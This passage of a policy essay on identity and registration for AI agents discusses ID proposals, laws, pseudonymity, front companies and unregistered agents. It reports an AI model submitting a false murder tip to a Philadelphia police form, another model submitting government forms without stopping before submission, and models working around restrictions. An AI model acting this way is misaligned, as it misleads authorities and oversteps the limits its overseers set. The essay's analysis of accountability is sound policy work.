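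### A false tip in Philadelphia

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about that instance available to the people who deal with it. They argued that without an ID, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and someone facing a malfunctioning system may not know whom to ask to shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and another group of colleagues, treats IDs as part of a larger set of shared systems that would also help people detect and undo harm.

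An incident in 2026 shows where an ID might help. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying that it might have information about the case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

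Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, and the police had not known about it until then. Fortune doesn't report when Anthropic discovered the tip, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from detecting it and how much from reporting it.

| Step | What happened | Would an identifier have helped? |
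|---|---|---|
| Keeping the tip out | The website accepted the form | Yes, if the website had checked for identifiers and turned agents away |
| Noticing the tip | The police learned of it from Anthropic | Only if the website had alerted someone to tips from agents |
| Finding out who sent it | Anthropic came forward | Yes, if the police had noticed the tip first |
| Telling the police | Anthropic did so on 7 October | No, because Anthropic could already find out whose website it was |

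An identifier would not have shortened the 81 days, because police didn't know about the tip. If they had noticed it in July, an identifier would have saved the most time in finding out who sent it, since they could have contacted Anthropic the same day instead of trying to trace a network address.

The case also gives little support for registering owners separately from operators. Anthropic was running its own model for its own purposes, so a signature with the company's key would have been enough. Registering owners would have mattered more if one of Anthropic's customers had sent the agent.

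A delegation that let the agent read pages but not submit forms might have prevented the tip, but something other than the model would have had to enforce that limit. In a separate incident that Anthropic disclosed, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic also said that in most of the cases it reported, Claude had worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. The simplest protection would have been for Anthropic to block form submissions in the model's browser, which requires no credential.

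Anthropic had no reason to hide the agent's identity and reported the incident itself. Someone who wanted to flood the police with false leads would leave the identifier out. The police couldn't easily reject every tip that lacks an identifier, because witnesses may come forward only if they can stay anonymous.

### What the law asks for

Several existing laws address the narrower question of whether people know they are dealing with a machine. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, generally requires companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. A California law that took effect in 2019 prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. An agent could satisfy either rule by saying that it is an AI, without naming its owner.

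China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires many online services to verify their users' real identities. This can connect an account to a person, but it doesn't give each agent using the account its own identity. In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents, which recommends that organisations keep humans accountable for what their agents do.

Technical standards for agent identity are also missing, and Reid and colleagues list them among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill. A law requiring every agent to carry an identifier would be hard to apply until people agreed on what the identifier should contain and who could issue it.

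### Anonymity

People may want an agent to ask about an illness, look for a divorce lawyer or report an employer without revealing who they are. If the agent showed the same identifier everywhere, websites could link its visits, as they probably can with AgentBook's shared humanId. Drake acknowledges that a permanent identifier is easy to track by design and can expose information about the person behind the agent. The October version would let an application prove an agent's level without revealing its identifier, but Drake leaves the details to other designers.

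A common reply is that agents could use pseudonyms, with a registrar revealing the owner's name only under a legal order. Ana's registrar would know her name, but each website would see a different code. If her agent committed fraud, the victim could ask a court to order the registrar to name her. Number plates work similarly, since most passers-by can read the number but can't look up the owner.

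This would protect Ana from websites trying to identify her, but less well from a government that can easily get an order for her name. A whistleblower might reasonably decide not to rely on it. The registrar's list of names would also attract thieves. Two organisations in different countries could each hold half of the information needed to identify her, so that neither could do it alone, but splitting it would slow down legitimate requests. Because each website receives a different code, websites couldn't share a ban on Ana's agents without the registrar's help.

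A less intrusive rule would require an identified owner only where an agent could do serious harm. A website has little need to know who is behind an agent that reads a public page, but a bank has good reason to find out before an agent moves $50,000. The rule would leave most everyday browsing anonymous, but it would do nothing about large numbers of agents that each do something harmless on its own, such as leaving a review.

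### Hired names and front companies

A court order is useful only if the registrar has the right name. The people who took Idena's tests for pay were real, but other people controlled their accounts. An organiser could likewise pay someone to register as the owner of 1,000 agents. A victim who obtained the name might find that this person had no money and didn't know what the agents had done.

A front company can serve the same purpose. If one costs $100 to set up, an attacker who needed 24,000 separate owners would spend $2.4 million, compared with $6,240 for American phone verifications. Registering agents to companies could therefore be a strong defence against some Sybil attacks. But an attacker planning one large fraud needs only one company, and could close it once the money was gone.

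Registrars could make this harder by checking who controls a company, as banks often do. They could also require a deposit or insurance for agents that handle large sums, so that a victim could recover something even if the owner disappeared. These requirements would also cost honest owners money, so an individual who wants an agent to sort email shouldn't have to meet the same ones as a company whose agents manage other people's savings.

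### Agents abroad and agents that never register

An owner can also register in a country where registrars ask few questions or courts ignore foreign requests. Drake answers that each service can decide which registrars to trust, based on where they are and whether anyone can hold them legally responsible. A shop could then refuse agents from a careless registrar, but this would also exclude honest owners who had no better registrar available, many of them probably in poorer countries. Even a correct name may not lead to a penalty, as Anthropic's accusations against Chinese companies showed.

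The hardest problem is that a fraudster can choose not to register. Supporters of registration can reply that if honest agents have identifiers, a service can give them generous limits and treat the rest with suspicion, without having to catch fraudsters directly. This should work in a marketplace that controls who may enter. Reid and colleagues distinguish such shared environments, where organisations have agreed on a set of rules, from the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents.

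On the open internet, an unregistered agent can pretend to be a person using an ordinary browser. A website that can't tell the difference has to either let the agent in or apply the same restrictions to people who haven't identified themselves. If enough websites chose to restrict both, a rule meant for agents would end up requiring everyone to identify themselves. Adler and colleagues hoped anonymous personhood credentials would prevent this.
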